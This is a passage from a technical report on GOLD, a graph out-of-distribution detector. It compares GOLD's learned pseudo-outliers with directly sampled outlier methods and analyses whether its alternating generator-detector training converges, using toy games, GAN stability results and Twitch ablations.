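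The detector therefore learns how the familiar embeddings have changed since the start of the round. This helps it detect real outliers only if their embeddings resemble the earlier ones, for instance because the encoder has strengthened features that outliers lack.

GOLD's detector works because each round ends with a detector step, so training always stops while the classifier is ahead of the generator. Suppose someone added one more generator step and then trained only the last layer and the detector, with the encoder frozen. The closer the new imitation, the more this extra training would flatten the energies and undo the separation. The stopping rule wouldn't prevent this, because it relies on classification accuracy, which doesn't show how well the energies separate outliers.

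In Wang and colleagues' comparisons, training the diffusion model once and never refitting it gave an AUROC of 84.6% on Twitch, against 99.5% for the full method. Drawing new samples from that model in every round gave 84.3%, so new samples did not make up for the lack of refitting. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results in one place to samples that are too close to the familiar data, and in another to samples whose energies end up too far away. These explanations seem to conflict, but they could both be true at different times, with the samples close just after the generator is trained and far away once the encoder has changed.

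The quality of the imitation matters as well, in a way that is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues varied the number of noise steps in the diffusion model on Twitch:

| Noise steps | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 400 | 96.6% |
| 500 | 95.2% |
| 600 | 99.5% |
| 700 | 98.8% |
| 800 | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 17.4% |

More steps should in principle allow a closer imitation. Generation starts from pure noise, while the noisiest training embeddings still contain a trace of the original, which shrinks from about 13% of the embedding's size at 400 steps to under 1% at 1,000. The collapse to 17.4% at 1,000 steps would therefore fit the idea that too good an imitation ruins the training. But a detector that had merely learned nothing from its pseudo-outliers should score about the same as the plain energy method, which gets 51.2%, and a score of 17.4% means the ranking is reversed. Wang and colleagues instead attribute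 the drop to samples that vary too much, which would mean a worse imitation. They did not report how closely the samples matched the embeddings at each setting, so the two explanations can't be told apart.

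## Learned outliers and directly sampled outliers

GOLD first trains its generator to match the familiar embeddings, and later training turns the generator's samples into outliers. Most other methods that make their own outliers sample them directly from sparse parts of embedding space.

### What GOLD does without

GOLD avoids sampling outliers directly in three senses. It needs no real outliers, which is also true of most of the methods below. It has no rule for picking out unlikely points, since its algorithm never estimates how dense the familiar embeddings are at a given place. And no loss rewards its generator for producing outliers, whereas the loss used by Lee and colleagues drew their generator towards images that the classifier was unsure about.

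GOLD still involves sampling, because Wang and colleagues use the generator's draws as outliers. These draws should be ordinary when first generated, unlike directly sampled outliers, which should be unusual from the start.

### Gaussians and nearest neighbours

Direct sampling in embedding space goes back to virtual outlier synthesis (VOS). Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, argued that embeddings are easier to synthesise than images because they have far fewer dimensions. Each training iteration has four steps:

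1. Add the newest embeddings to a queue that holds the latest 1,000 from each class.
2. Compute the mean of each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share.
3. Draw 10,000 points from each class's Gaussian and keep only the least likely one.
4. Train a small network, whose only input is the energy, to tell the kept points from familiar inputs, and update the classifier with it.

GOLD's detector and its two-class loss are based on the last step. When Du and colleagues replaced the two-class loss with the squared margin loss of Liu and colleagues, FPR95 on driving scenes rose from 44.3% to 54.3%.

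The kept point's distance from the class mean depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a typical draw lies about 1.2 from the mean, in units of the class's own spread, and the least likely of 10,000 draws lies about 4.3 from it. In 64 dimensions, the size of GOLD's embeddings, these distances are about 8.0 and 10.7, so the kept point is only a third further out than a typical draw. That is a good place for an outlier if the class is Gaussian, but if the class has heavier tails, some of its own embeddings lie further out than the sampled outliers.

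*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that embeddings are Gaussian. It scales every embedding to length 1 and measures the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k in the hundreds. The embeddings with the largest distances are treated as the boundary. NPOS adds Gaussian noise to each of these several times and keeps the noisy copy with the largest k-th-neighbour distance. A small network then learns to separate the kept points from the familiar embeddings. This network takes the whole embedding as input, whereas the one in VOS takes only the energy.

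The comparison with VOS used 100 ImageNet classes and a fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained model that links images to text. Tao and colleagues tested each sampler with two classification losses, ordinary cross-entropy and one that pulls every embedding towards a prototype of its class. The table gives the average FPR95 over four sets of outliers.

| Classification loss | VOS | NPOS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 19.2% | 17.9% |
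| Pulls embeddings towards class prototypes | 15.1% | 5.8% |

Sampling outliers with nearest neighbours, as NPOS does, beat sampling them from a Gaussian by a wide margin only when training also packed each class tightly. With ordinary cross-entropy the two were almost level, and that comparison also mixes two different test-time scores. On the full ImageNet, with the prototype loss for both, NPOS had a lower FPR95 (37.9% against 41.3% for the Gaussian method), but it was worse on two of the four outlier sets, and the AUROCs differed by at most 0.03 points.

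*OVOR* (2024), which applied NPOS to classifiers that learn new classes over time, notes that some NPOS outliers can also fall inside the training data. Tao and colleagues found that performance dropped when the noise variance reached 10, and suggested that the outliers then overlapped with familiar embeddings. That seems unlikely, because noise of that variance in 500 dimensions has a length of about 71, while the embeddings have length 1. The drop seems more likely to have come from outliers that were far too easy to detect.

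### Boundaries, flat directions and learned exploration

Later methods mostly keep the idea of a starting point plus a push, and change how they choose the two.

*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier's decision boundary to create outliers. It moves each familiar embedding in small fixed steps that raise its classification loss, and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. It then takes the embeddings that needed the fewest steps and pushes them over the boundary and a few steps further. The image generator Stable Diffusion turns the results into training images. For this to work, the encoder must first learn embeddings that match CLIP's text embeddings. The weakness is that a boundary between two known classes need not be an edge of the data. If cats and dogs lie close together, a cat embedding pushed across the boundary may land among the dogs.

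Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, create outliers in directions where a class barely varies, so even a small step is unusual. For each class they compute the principal components of its embeddings, set aside the leading ones that together explain 90% of the variance, and step away from the class mean along one or all of the rest. To set the step length, they score a held-out calibration set by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how atypical a point is by dividing each deviation by the spread in that direction. They place the outliers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those scores, which should make them neither trivial to detect nor impossible to separate.

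Sparse regions also contain points that are merely meaningless, according to Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*. A point may be isolated because it lies at the edge of a class, or because it has drifted towards another class or somewhere that no decoder can turn into a sensible input. Their method scores a point z by how costly it would be to reach it from the familiar embeddings, using a smoothed form of optimal transport, the theory of moving mass from one distribution to another at the lowest cost:

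E(z) = −ε log [average over familiar embeddings u of exp(−d(z, u)/ε)]

Here d is a distance-like function and ε sets how far each embedding's influence reaches. The method starts from the embeddings with the highest scores, adds noise, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate that still points in roughly the same direction as the class's reference vector. Sun and Liu acknowledge that when d is squared distance, ranking points by E is the same as ranking them by an ordinary kernel density estimate, a sum of small bumps centred on the data. In that case, the new part of the method is the check on direction.

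*Learning to Explore* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to move through the embedding space of whole graphs. The agent is penalised for coming too close to any cluster of familiar graphs, and a sphere around all the data limits how far it can go. A decoder turns the points it reaches into graphs. Sun, Yang and colleagues argue for this method on the grounds that fixed rules can't adapt to find the most informative outliers. But the agent's reward is itself a fixed rule, because it depends only on distances to cluster centres and on the clusters' radii. The agent learns to satisfy this rule but gets no signal about which outliers would improve the detector.

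### Outliers written as text

When each node carries text, such as the abstract of a paper, a language model can supply the outliers. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*. In the first, GPT-4o-mini classified 200 unlabelled nodes using the names of the known classes, and the nodes it assigned to none of those classes became training outliers. In the second, it wrote ten new texts for each outlier class.

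On Pubmed, a network of medical papers, the first method reached an AUROC of 89.9%, compared with 66.3% for the best method that trains without outliers. The gain on Wiki-CS, a network of computer-science articles, was much smaller. Both methods used more information about the real outliers than the word "synthetic" suggests. The first drew its 200 nodes from a graph that contained the real outlier classes, so the nodes the model flagged correctly were real outliers, and the method avoided only the labelling. The text-writing method received the names of the outlier classes. Both methods also tuned a loss weight on a validation set that included real outliers.

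Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs*, give the language model only the known labels and let it choose the new topics, some close to the familiar ones and some distant. They first link each new node at random to a few familiar nodes, and the model uses those neighbours' labels when it writes the text. This addresses a problem that Wang and colleagues leave open, since GOLD's pseudo-outliers have no links. The energy loss then pushes the energy of each new node a set margin above that of the familiar node it is linked to.

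### A ring-shaped class

Suppose a class has two-dimensional embeddings that form a ring. Their distance from the origin averages 3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and every direction is equally common. The class mean is then the origin, in the middle of the hole, where there are no embeddings. Real outliers could lie in the hole or outside the ring.

VOS fits a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 2.1 in each direction. Its density is highest at the centre of the hole and only 37% as high on the ring. VOS discards the 47% of raw draws that land in the hole because they have the highest density. The draw it keeps lies about 9 from the centre, three times as far out as the ring. Training would therefore never include an outlier in the hole.

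**NPOS** does better on this ring, provided the embeddings are not rescaled to length 1, which would flatten the ring onto a circle. The embeddings with the most distant neighbours lie on the inner and outer edges of the band, so adding noise to them produces outliers both in the hole and outside the ring. Slightly more land outside, because the ring curves around a point in the hole, which puts that point closer to its neighbours.

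The transport score of Sun and Liu behaves similarly. With squared distance and ε = 1, the score for an infinitely thin ring is about 2.4 on the ring, 9.0 at the centre and 11.7 at a point 3 units outside. But the check on direction assumes that a class lies in one direction from the origin, so even at its loosest setting it rejects half of the ring.

The method of Karzanov and Detyniecki needs a direction in which the embeddings vary little, and this plane has none because the ring varies equally in every direction. Adding a third coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 provides one. The outliers then lie 0.24 to 0.29 units directly above and below the centre of the hole. They are real outliers, more than 2 units from even the innermost embeddings, but they are only slightly unusual by Mahalanobis distance, which relies on a mean and a covariance, as the Gaussian in VOS does.

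The exploring agent would treat the hole in a ring-shaped cluster as part of the cluster, because it measures distance from the cluster's centre and is penalised anywhere closer than the farthest member. If the ring were the only class, the outer sphere would also end at that farthest member, so the agent would settle at the ring's outer edge. In practice, the method first trains its encoder to form compact clusters, which makes a ring unlikely.

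BOOD needs a second class because a single class has no decision boundary. If the second class lay to the right of the ring, the outliers would gather on the ring's right side. A language model generates text without access to the embedding space, so whether one of its texts lands in the hole depends entirely on the encoder.

GOLD's generator would learn to place its samples on the ring. If the detector step then lengthened the familiar embeddings, as energy losses often do, the ring might grow from radius 3 to radius 5. The old samples would form a ring of outliers inside the hole, with none outside. The same would happen after each refit, so the pseudo-outliers would always be on the inner side. If the ring instead moved one unit sideways, the old and new rings would cross at two points, where the pseudo-outliers would overlap with familiar embeddings.

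A classifier with a linear last layer can't use the energy alone to reject everything on both sides of the ring, whichever outliers it trains on, because the embeddings above an energy threshold form a convex region. The small networks that VOS and GOLD apply to the energy could get around this.

### What each approach costs

| Source of outliers | What it assumes | What sets their distance from the data | What it needs besides the classifier |
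|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | Each class is a Gaussian | Number of draws | Small network on the energy |
| NPOS | Distant neighbours mark the edge | Size of the noise | Small network on the embedding |
| BOOD | Useful outliers lie just past class boundaries | Step size and extra steps | CLIP and Stable Diffusion |
| Low-variance directions | Each class is flat in some directions | Percentiles of a calibration set | Held-out familiar data |
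| Optimal transport | Distance and direction reflect meaning | Score threshold and size of the noise | Class reference vectors and a decoder |
| Exploring agent | Compact clusters | Safety margin and outer sphere | Autoencoder and agent |
| Language model | Node text reveals the outliers | Wording of the prompt | Language model and text encoder |
| GOLD | The generator can learn the shape | Training between refits | Generator and small network on the energy |

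The best argument for GOLD's approach is that a learned generator assumes the least about shape. In principle, a diffusion model can learn a ring, several clusters or a more unusual shape. But it has to learn that shape from the data, and graphs may not supply much. A sampling rule requires less learning and runs faster. Tao and colleagues trained NPOS in 30.8 minutes and VOS in 30.0, and neither needs a generator.

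Direct methods also have a setting for how far away the outliers are. In GOLD, this distance depends on the loss weights, the margins and the number of epochs between refits, none of which corresponds to a particular distance. A distance setting is less useful when the method then decodes the embedding into an image. *GOOD* criticises methods that perturb an embedding and then decode it, because a small change in the embedding can alter the image by a large and unpredictable amount. It generates its own outliers with 25 combinations of two step sizes, because outliers that are too close add little and outliers that are too far away leave the boundary loose.

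Many methods in the table can't be used on ordinary graphs because they depend on pretrained models. BOOD needs an image generator, and the language-model methods need text. VOS, NPOS and the low-variance method need only embeddings and class labels.

### The missing comparison

No published test appears to compare GOLD with VOS, NPOS or any later sampling method on the same graphs. Wang and colleagues leave out the image-based methods because transferring them to graphs is non-trivial. That is a good reason to exclude methods that produce whole images, but a weak one to exclude VOS and NPOS, which work on embeddings, as GOLD does. The obstacles to using VOS and NPOS on graphs are smaller. A shared covariance matrix in 64 dimensions has 2,080 separate entries, and the smallest familiar graph has 904 nodes in three classes, or about 300 per class, whereas VOS kept 1,000 per class. Sampled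 embeddings would also have no links, but the embeddings GOLD generates have none either.

The closest comparisons use images, and their learned generator is the GAN of Lee and colleagues. Liao and colleagues compare it with several sampling methods, including DreamOOD, which samples unlikely points in a text-aligned embedding space and decodes them with a diffusion model. The table gives the average FPR95.

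| Source of outliers | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain energy score) | 80.2% | 48.7% |
| GAN | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| VOS | 74.0% | 49.0% |
| NPOS | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| DreamOOD | 40.3% | 38.8% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 35.4% |

The GAN did worse than training without any outliers, and it lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about nine points. The ranking of the other methods is less stable across datasets. BOOD's large lead on CIFAR-100 shrinks to about three points on ImageNet-100, where VOS does no better than the plain energy score. NPOS beats VOS on ImageNet-100 only because of one outlier set of textures, where its FPR95 is 9.0% against 66.1% for VOS. On the other three sets, NPOS is worse by 11 to 14 points.

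Du and colleagues ran a similar test on object detection, where the model finds and labels objects within a picture. Training on real outliers gave an AUROC of 90.2%, compared with 88.7% for VOS, 86.0% for plain Gaussian noise in embedding space, and 83.7% for the GAN. They describe the loss for the GAN's images inconsistently, so the loss may account for part of the GAN's lower AUROC.

These results are evidence against a generator that makes whole images and learns from the classifier's uncertainty, but we can infer little from them about one that imitates embeddings and then stays fixed while the encoder changes. A direct test would keep GOLD's encoder, losses and energy averaging, and replace only the generator with the sampling rule from VOS or NPOS. If the scores did not drop, the diffusion model would be unnecessary.

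## Whether the alternation settles: cycles, divergence and collapse

GOLD's generator step closes the gap that its detector step opens, so repeating the two steps need not settle. When training minimizes a single loss, every small enough step lowers it, and the loss has a lower limit. Two models trained against each other have no such guarantee. They can cycle forever or diverge further with each step, and the generator can also collapse onto a few kinds of sample.

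### A game of two numbers

The simplest example is f(x, y) = xy, where one player chooses x to make f small and the other chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if both players take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they move by the rule

x → x − 0.1y, y → y + 0.1x

The new squared distance from the equilibrium is (x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)², which equals 1.01 · (x² + y²). Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √1.01, so after 100 steps it has grown by a factor of about 1.64. With smaller steps, the distance grows more slowly but still grows.

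If the players alternate, y responds to the new x. From (1, 0), the first two rounds lead to (1, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.199). The quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant, so the pair moves round an ellipse, between 0.976 and 1.026 from the centre, never settling there. Each lap takes about 63 rounds. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that alternating players stay bounded and cycle, whereas simultaneous players drift away.

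The average of all the points visited does approach (0, 0), because each full lap cancels out and only the unfinished part of the last one remains. Most of the recent theory on alternation is about such averages. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) studied games in which each player spreads probability over a fixed list of moves. If the equilibrium gives every move some probability, the error of the averaged strategies shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. Their worst-case calculations suggest that with simultaneous steps the error shrinks only as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many steps would cut it tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

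Three papers from 2026 extend this to the methods behind poker programs. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* finds the best possible rates for a measure of regret suited to alternating players, and this regret bounds their distance from equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* studies the convergence of the latest strategies as well as the averaged ones. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* notes, however, that with two widely used algorithms the strategies can keep cycling while their averages converge.

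A poker program can play its averaged strategy, but averaging the weights of several neural networks may produce a network that behaves like none of them. GOLD keeps its latest classifier instead. Payoffs in games like poker are also linear in each player's strategy, while a neural network's loss is not linear in its weights. According to *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025), plain gradient descent-ascent is not guaranteed to converge even when the objective is convex for one player and concave for the other, and an earlier analysis of alternating steps holds only near a solution.

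### Games without an equilibrium

The game xy at least has an equilibrium for the players to circle, but Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that some GAN games have none. In their main example, the data follow a bell curve that is wider than any the generator can produce. If the data have variance 4 and the generator's samples have variance 1 and the same mean, the best discriminator gives a sample at 0 a 33% chance of being real and a sample at 3 a 94% chance, because the generator rarely produces samples that far out. Against that discriminator, the generator does better by shifting all of its samples to one side. The discriminator then adjusts to the shift, and the pair never settles.

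If the generator can match the data exactly, the game has an equilibrium in which it does so and the discriminator is constant. As Farnia and Ozdaglar point out, matching the data on a finite training set means reproducing the training samples, which is of little use, and the usual constraints on the generator rule it out.

They also looked for equilibria in practice. They trained three standard kinds of GAN on two image collections, handwritten digits and faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. If training had reached an equilibrium, the generator's loss could not have fallen further. Instead, it dropped quickly in all six cases, and the images lost their quality altogether. The image quality had evidently depended on the discriminator continuing to change.

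GOLD's generator would pass this test. It learns to imitate a frozen encoder's embeddings, and its training doesn't depend on the detector, so more training with everything else fixed should only improve the imitation. The detector step is the unstable half of GOLD, because when the pseudo-outliers are fixed, nothing in that step brings the familiar embeddings back towards them.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that a Nash equilibrium is the wrong goal for such games because it suits players who move at the same time, while a GAN's generator moves first and its discriminator responds. They give sin(x + y) as an example of a smooth game with no equilibrium. Wherever both slopes are zero, the function is either at a peak in both variables or at the bottom of a valley in both, so one player can always do better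 by moving.

Their replacement is the local minimax point. At such a point (x*, y*), the second player can't raise f by a small change in y. The first player can't lower f by a small change in x either, once the second player has been allowed to respond. Formally, for every small enough δ, all x and y within δ of the point satisfy

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max f(x, y′)

where the maximum runs over all y′ within h(δ) of y*, and h(δ) shrinks to zero along with δ.

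In the game f = −x² + 5xy − y², the first player chooses x to minimize f and the second chooses y to maximize it. The point (0, 0) isn't an equilibrium, because if y stays at 0, f is −x² and the first player gains by moving away. But the second player's best response to x is y = 2.5x, which makes f equal to 5.25x². A first player who anticipates this response stays at 0, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) shows that, under mild conditions, every local equilibrium is also a local minimax point, so the minimax definition only adds solutions. Jin and colleagues proved that if the second player learns much faster than the first, the stable resting points of gradient descent-ascent are the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases.

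Finding such a point can be very hard. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that even approximate local solutions are PPAD-hard to find when a joint constraint links the two players' choices. PPAD problems always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. Computing equilibria of ordinary games is a well-known example. In most real games, though, the players choose independently. Bernasconi and Castiglioni showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) that the problem stays PPAD-hard in this case, even when each player only picks numbers between 0 and 1.

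This is a worst-case result, and particular games can be easy. It does show that bumpy losses alone can't explain the trouble, since gradient descent can handle those. When one network lowers one loss, that loss measures progress, and a run can't return to a point it has improved on. Bernasconi and Castiglioni connect the lack of such a measure in min-max problems to the tendency of algorithms to cycle. GOLD also lacks a common measure of progress, because its two steps have different objectives.

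Their proof could not use the method of earlier hardness proofs for games with separate objectives, which made one player imitate the other. That method fails in a min-max game because the imitated player gains by escaping, which describes GOLD's situation fairly well.

### A GAN with two parameters

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analyses a GAN simple enough to solve by hand. In this "Dirac-GAN", every real data point is 0, the generator always outputs one number, θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope ψ. If θ starts at 1, the discriminator tilts its line to separate 1 from 0, which pushes θ towards 0. The line is steepest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots. The discriminator then tilts the line the other way, and the same thing happens from the other side.

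Near the solution, the game behaves like the game xy again, but at half speed. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant. Simultaneous steps of any size make the parameters spiral outwards, while alternating steps make them circle the solution.

With the standard GAN loss, alternating steps circle near the solution instead of converging, even when each player makes several updates per turn. They diverge if the learning rate exceeds 4/√(n_g · n_d), where n_g and n_d are the numbers of generator and discriminator updates per turn. This limit is 4 with one update each, but only 0.04 with a hundred each. Long turns, like the hundreds of generator epochs in GOLD, therefore narrow the range of learning rates that avoid divergence in a game of this kind.

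A gradient penalty makes the Dirac-GAN converge. The discriminator pays a cost of (γ/2)ψ² for having any slope, which acts like friction on a pendulum. In the linearised game, the distance from the solution then behaves like exp(λt), with

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

Without the penalty, λ is purely imaginary and the players circle. With γ = 0.5 they spiral inwards, and with γ = 1 the rotation disappears and both values of λ are −0.5. A stronger penalty isn't always better. With γ = 10 one of the values is about −0.025, so the generator moves towards the data very slowly because the penalty keeps the discriminator's slope small.

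In a full GAN, the penalty applies to the squared length of the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input, and it has to be centred on zero. A popular alternative pulls the length towards 1, so the discriminator keeps a slope even when the generator is perfect, and training fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN. Mescheder and colleagues proved that general GANs converge with a zero-centred penalty on either real or generated data, if training starts close enough to the solution and the generator can reproduce the data. On images, training without a penalty soon collapsed, and a penalty on real data alone was enough to train a model of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

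The restriction to a region near the solution matters in practice. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on images of stacked digits, which come in 1,000 equally common combinations. With the penalty on real data only, training diverged early, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. The discriminator's gradient exploded on generated data, and they argue that this happened because a penalty on real data hardly restrains the discriminator there when training is far from the solution. With penalties on both real and generated data, training was stable.

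Stability removed much of the need for the other tricks used in GAN training. Huang and colleagues' simplified model, R3GAN, scored 2.75 on a standard measure of the quality of generated faces, where lower is better, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2 with a network of the same size. Mescheder and colleagues' theorem and the one Huang and colleagues proved for their new loss still apply only near a solution.

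GOLD uses no gradient penalty. It may not need one for the reason a GAN does, since its generator doesn't follow the detector's slope and so a steep detector can't destabilize it. Its encoder does follow the slope of the energy, though. Penalizing that slope at the familiar embeddings would weaken the push on them, but would also flatten the energy differences that the detector relies on. Wang and colleagues did not try it.

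### Mode collapse

A generator can suffer from mode collapse even when training is stable. The term means that the generator produces only a few kinds of sample, but it is often also used for the milder case in which some kinds are missing. In the experiment with stacked digits, training with the ordinary GAN loss and both penalties was stable, but the generator produced only 693 of the 1,000 combinations.

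Huang and colleagues trace this to the discriminator judging each sample alone. If a single boundary separates all the real data from all the generated samples, the generator can lower its loss fastest by moving its samples just past that boundary, and nothing pushes any of them toward the parts of the data it has missed. The loss they propose instead compares each generated sample with a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real sample. A generator trained with it covered all 1,000 combinations, and much more evenly, with a divergence from uniform of 0.08 instead of 0.93.

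A GAN's generator is vulnerable to mode collapse because its loss averages over its own samples, so a kind of data that it never produces never enters the average. A denoising loss averages over the real embeddings instead, so those the model hasn't learned still add to the loss. Suppose half of the familiar embeddings are exactly −3 and half are exactly 3, and the model has learned only about −3. At a noise step that gives the embedding and the noise equal weight, the model's noise prediction is off by 6 for every embedding at 3. That is a squared error of 36, so the average loss is 18. A model that had learned both values would have a loss of about 0.04 at that step, and a gap this large would soon lead training to correct the omission.

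The reconstruction term of a variational autoencoder protects against collapse in the same way, since every real embedding must be recoverable from its code. Both of GOLD's generators are therefore less likely than a GAN to leave out a whole class. Instead, they tend to put some samples between clusters, where no data lie. This error is preferable when the goal is to produce outliers, as the earlier two-cluster example showed.

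### The encoder and the generator as a chase

None of these results settles whether GOLD's alternation converges, because it is neither a GAN nor a min-max game. The toy model below, which is original to this report and not from Wang and colleagues, illustrates one way the alternation could fail.

Let a single number m stand for the position of the familiar embeddings, and let g stand for the position of the imitations. In the detector step, the encoder chooses m to maximise

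(s/2)(m − g)² − (a/2)m²

The first part rewards distance from the imitations, as the energy losses do. The second penalises distance from 0, the best position for the class labels. The generator step closes the gap completely by setting g = m.

Setting the slope s(m − g) − am to zero gives m = −s·g/(a − s). This is a maximum only if s is less than a, in which case each round multiplies g by −s/(a − s). If s is larger than a, the encoder can move m arbitrarily far in a single step. The table starts from g = 1, with a = 1. It shows the position of the familiar embeddings after each detector step, with the gap to the imitations in brackets.

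| Round | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 (1.33) | −1 (2) | −1.50 (2.50) |
| 2 | 0.11 (0.44) | 1 (2) | 2.25 (3.75) |
| 3 | −0.04 (0.15) | −1 (2) | −3.38 (5.63) |
| 4 | 0.01 (0.05) | 1 (2) | 5.06 (8.44) |

With s = 0.25 the alternation settles, but the gap shrinks to zero, so the imitations coincide with the familiar embeddings and the detector has nothing left to learn. With s = 0.6 the embeddings jump from side to side, further each time, which would eventually ruin the classifier. A steady gap survives only at s = 0.5, where the embeddings alternate between two positions forever. In this model, the alternation can't both converge and keep a lasting gap between the familiar data and their imitations.

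The encoder in the table finds its best position in every round. GOLD's classifier gets only 5 to 20 epochs per round, and stopping before the best position can let the alternation settle. With s = 0.6 and gradient steps of size 0.1, starting each round from the position where the generator has just caught up, 10 steps multiply g by 0.16 and 20 steps by −0.40, so g settles in both cases. It takes 40 steps for the factor to reach −1.01, where the oscillation starts to grow. A generator that only partly catches up also damps the oscillation. If it covers half of the distance in each round, the factor of −1.5 becomes −0.25.

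The embeddings can return to where they were two rounds earlier because GOLD discards old pseudo-outliers. If the encoder instead faced the imitations from all rounds so far, weighted equally, then starting from 1 with s = 0.6 its positions would be −1.5, 0.38, 0.06 and 0.02. This sequence settles, whereas the original version diverges. The older imitations would also stay some distance from the familiar embeddings. Game theorists call this old idea of replying to an opponent's whole history fictitious play, and it can be slow. Nan and colleagues cite a proof that, even with alternation, it can't converge faster than 1/√T in the worst case. Storing old samples would add little overhead for GOLD, but it might be best to leave out the first few batches because an untrained encoder's embeddings would make poor outliers.

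### What a margin and the class labels change

The reward in the toy model grows with the square of the gap, which lets the embeddings diverge. A bounded margin removes that incentive. If the encoder's loss is (s/2)(4 − gap)² while the gap is less than 4, and zero after that, then with s = 0.6 the embeddings settle into alternating between about −1.09 and 1.09, with a gap of 2.18 in every round. They can't diverge, however large s is, and the gap doesn't vanish either.

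GOLD's margin for familiar nodes works differently because it sets a target for the energy itself, regardless of where the imitations are. In the toy model, this corresponds to a penalty of (s/2)(4 − m)² when m is below 4. The encoder then moves to 1.5 in the first round and stays there. The generator catches up, and the gap is zero from the second round on. A margin of this kind therefore stabilizes the alternation by stopping the encoder, and it leaves the detector with imitations that match the familiar data. The toy model omits the last layer, which also learns from the pseudo-outliers and can change the direction in which the encoder moves.

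GOLD's two-class loss is closer to the hopping version, since its push depends on the latest imitations and fades once the two groups are far apart. Its divergence regulariser is closer to the original toy, because training maximises an uncapped squared difference between the raw and the transformed energy. The energy regulariser is meant to be the loss of Liu and colleagues, but it would also be unbounded if the code followed the printed formula instead. The unresolved sign therefore matters for stability as well as direction. GOLD trains with Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient, so any runaway growth would be gradual and wouldn't multiply from round to round as it does in the table.

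The term (a/2)m² represents the classification loss, but that loss constrains the embeddings less than the term suggests. Raising every logit by the same amount lowers the energy and leaves the loss unchanged. In a space of 64 dimensions with at most 40 classes, an embedding can normally move in some direction that raises all the logits equally. The classification loss does not resist movement in that direction, so a is zero and any uncapped reward for distance dominates.

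In other directions, moving away from the imitations would push a node's embedding towards the wrong class. The classification loss then rises, and it rises faster the more wrong the classifier becomes. Ordinary training also lowers the familiar energies, even without the energy losses. Training on the labels therefore keeps the classes apart, but the margins, the short detector steps and the end of training are what stop the energies from drifting.

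### Signs of fragility on Twitch

The paper on GOLD does not prove that the alternation converges, since Proposition 1 concerns only the detector network. The only evidence comes from experiments on the Twitch data that vary the diffusion model's settings one at a time.

The table adds the other measures to the AUROCs for different numbers of noise steps. It also includes the tests of the final noise level, the noise added at the last step. The default is 600 steps with a final noise level of 0.02. The last column, calculated from the noise schedule, gives the weight of the original embedding in its noisiest version.

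| Setting | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on familiar nodes | Embedding left at last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 99.46% | 1.78% | 68.49% | 4.8% |
| 700 steps | 98.80% | 4.07% | 68.09% | 2.9% |
| 800 steps | 92.02% | 66.94% | 68.85% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 steps | 17.35% | 99.57% | 71.20% | 0.6% |
| Final noise 0.005 | 85.91% | 44.77% | 71.04% | 46% |
| Final noise 0.1 | 82.02% | 55.27% | 68.40% | under 0.001% |

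The detector already performs poorly at 800 steps. Its AUROC is 92%, but it accepts two thirds of the outliers at the usual threshold, compared with fewer than one in fifty at the default setting. Raising the final noise level fivefold or lowering it fourfold reduces the AUROC by 14 to 17 points. The starting noise level hardly matters, since the AUROC stayed between 99.43% and 99.52% when Wang and colleagues varied it a thousandfold.

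The final noise is low enough that almost half of each embedding remains at the last noising step. Generation starts from pure noise, so this mismatch may make the samples poor.

The collapse at 1,000 steps is harder to explain. If it came from removing the last trace of the embedding, a final noise level of 0.1 should do worse, because it removes far more, but that setting reaches 82%. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to overly varied samples, but chance may also have contributed. They report a spread, of 0.09 points, only for the default setting, so a single run that went wrong would look the same in their results as a setting that always fails. Alternating training that overshoots would be expected to produce such runs, with a good result on one side of a threshold and a reversed ranking on the other. Repeating the 1,000-step run with several random seeds would help distinguish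 these explanations.

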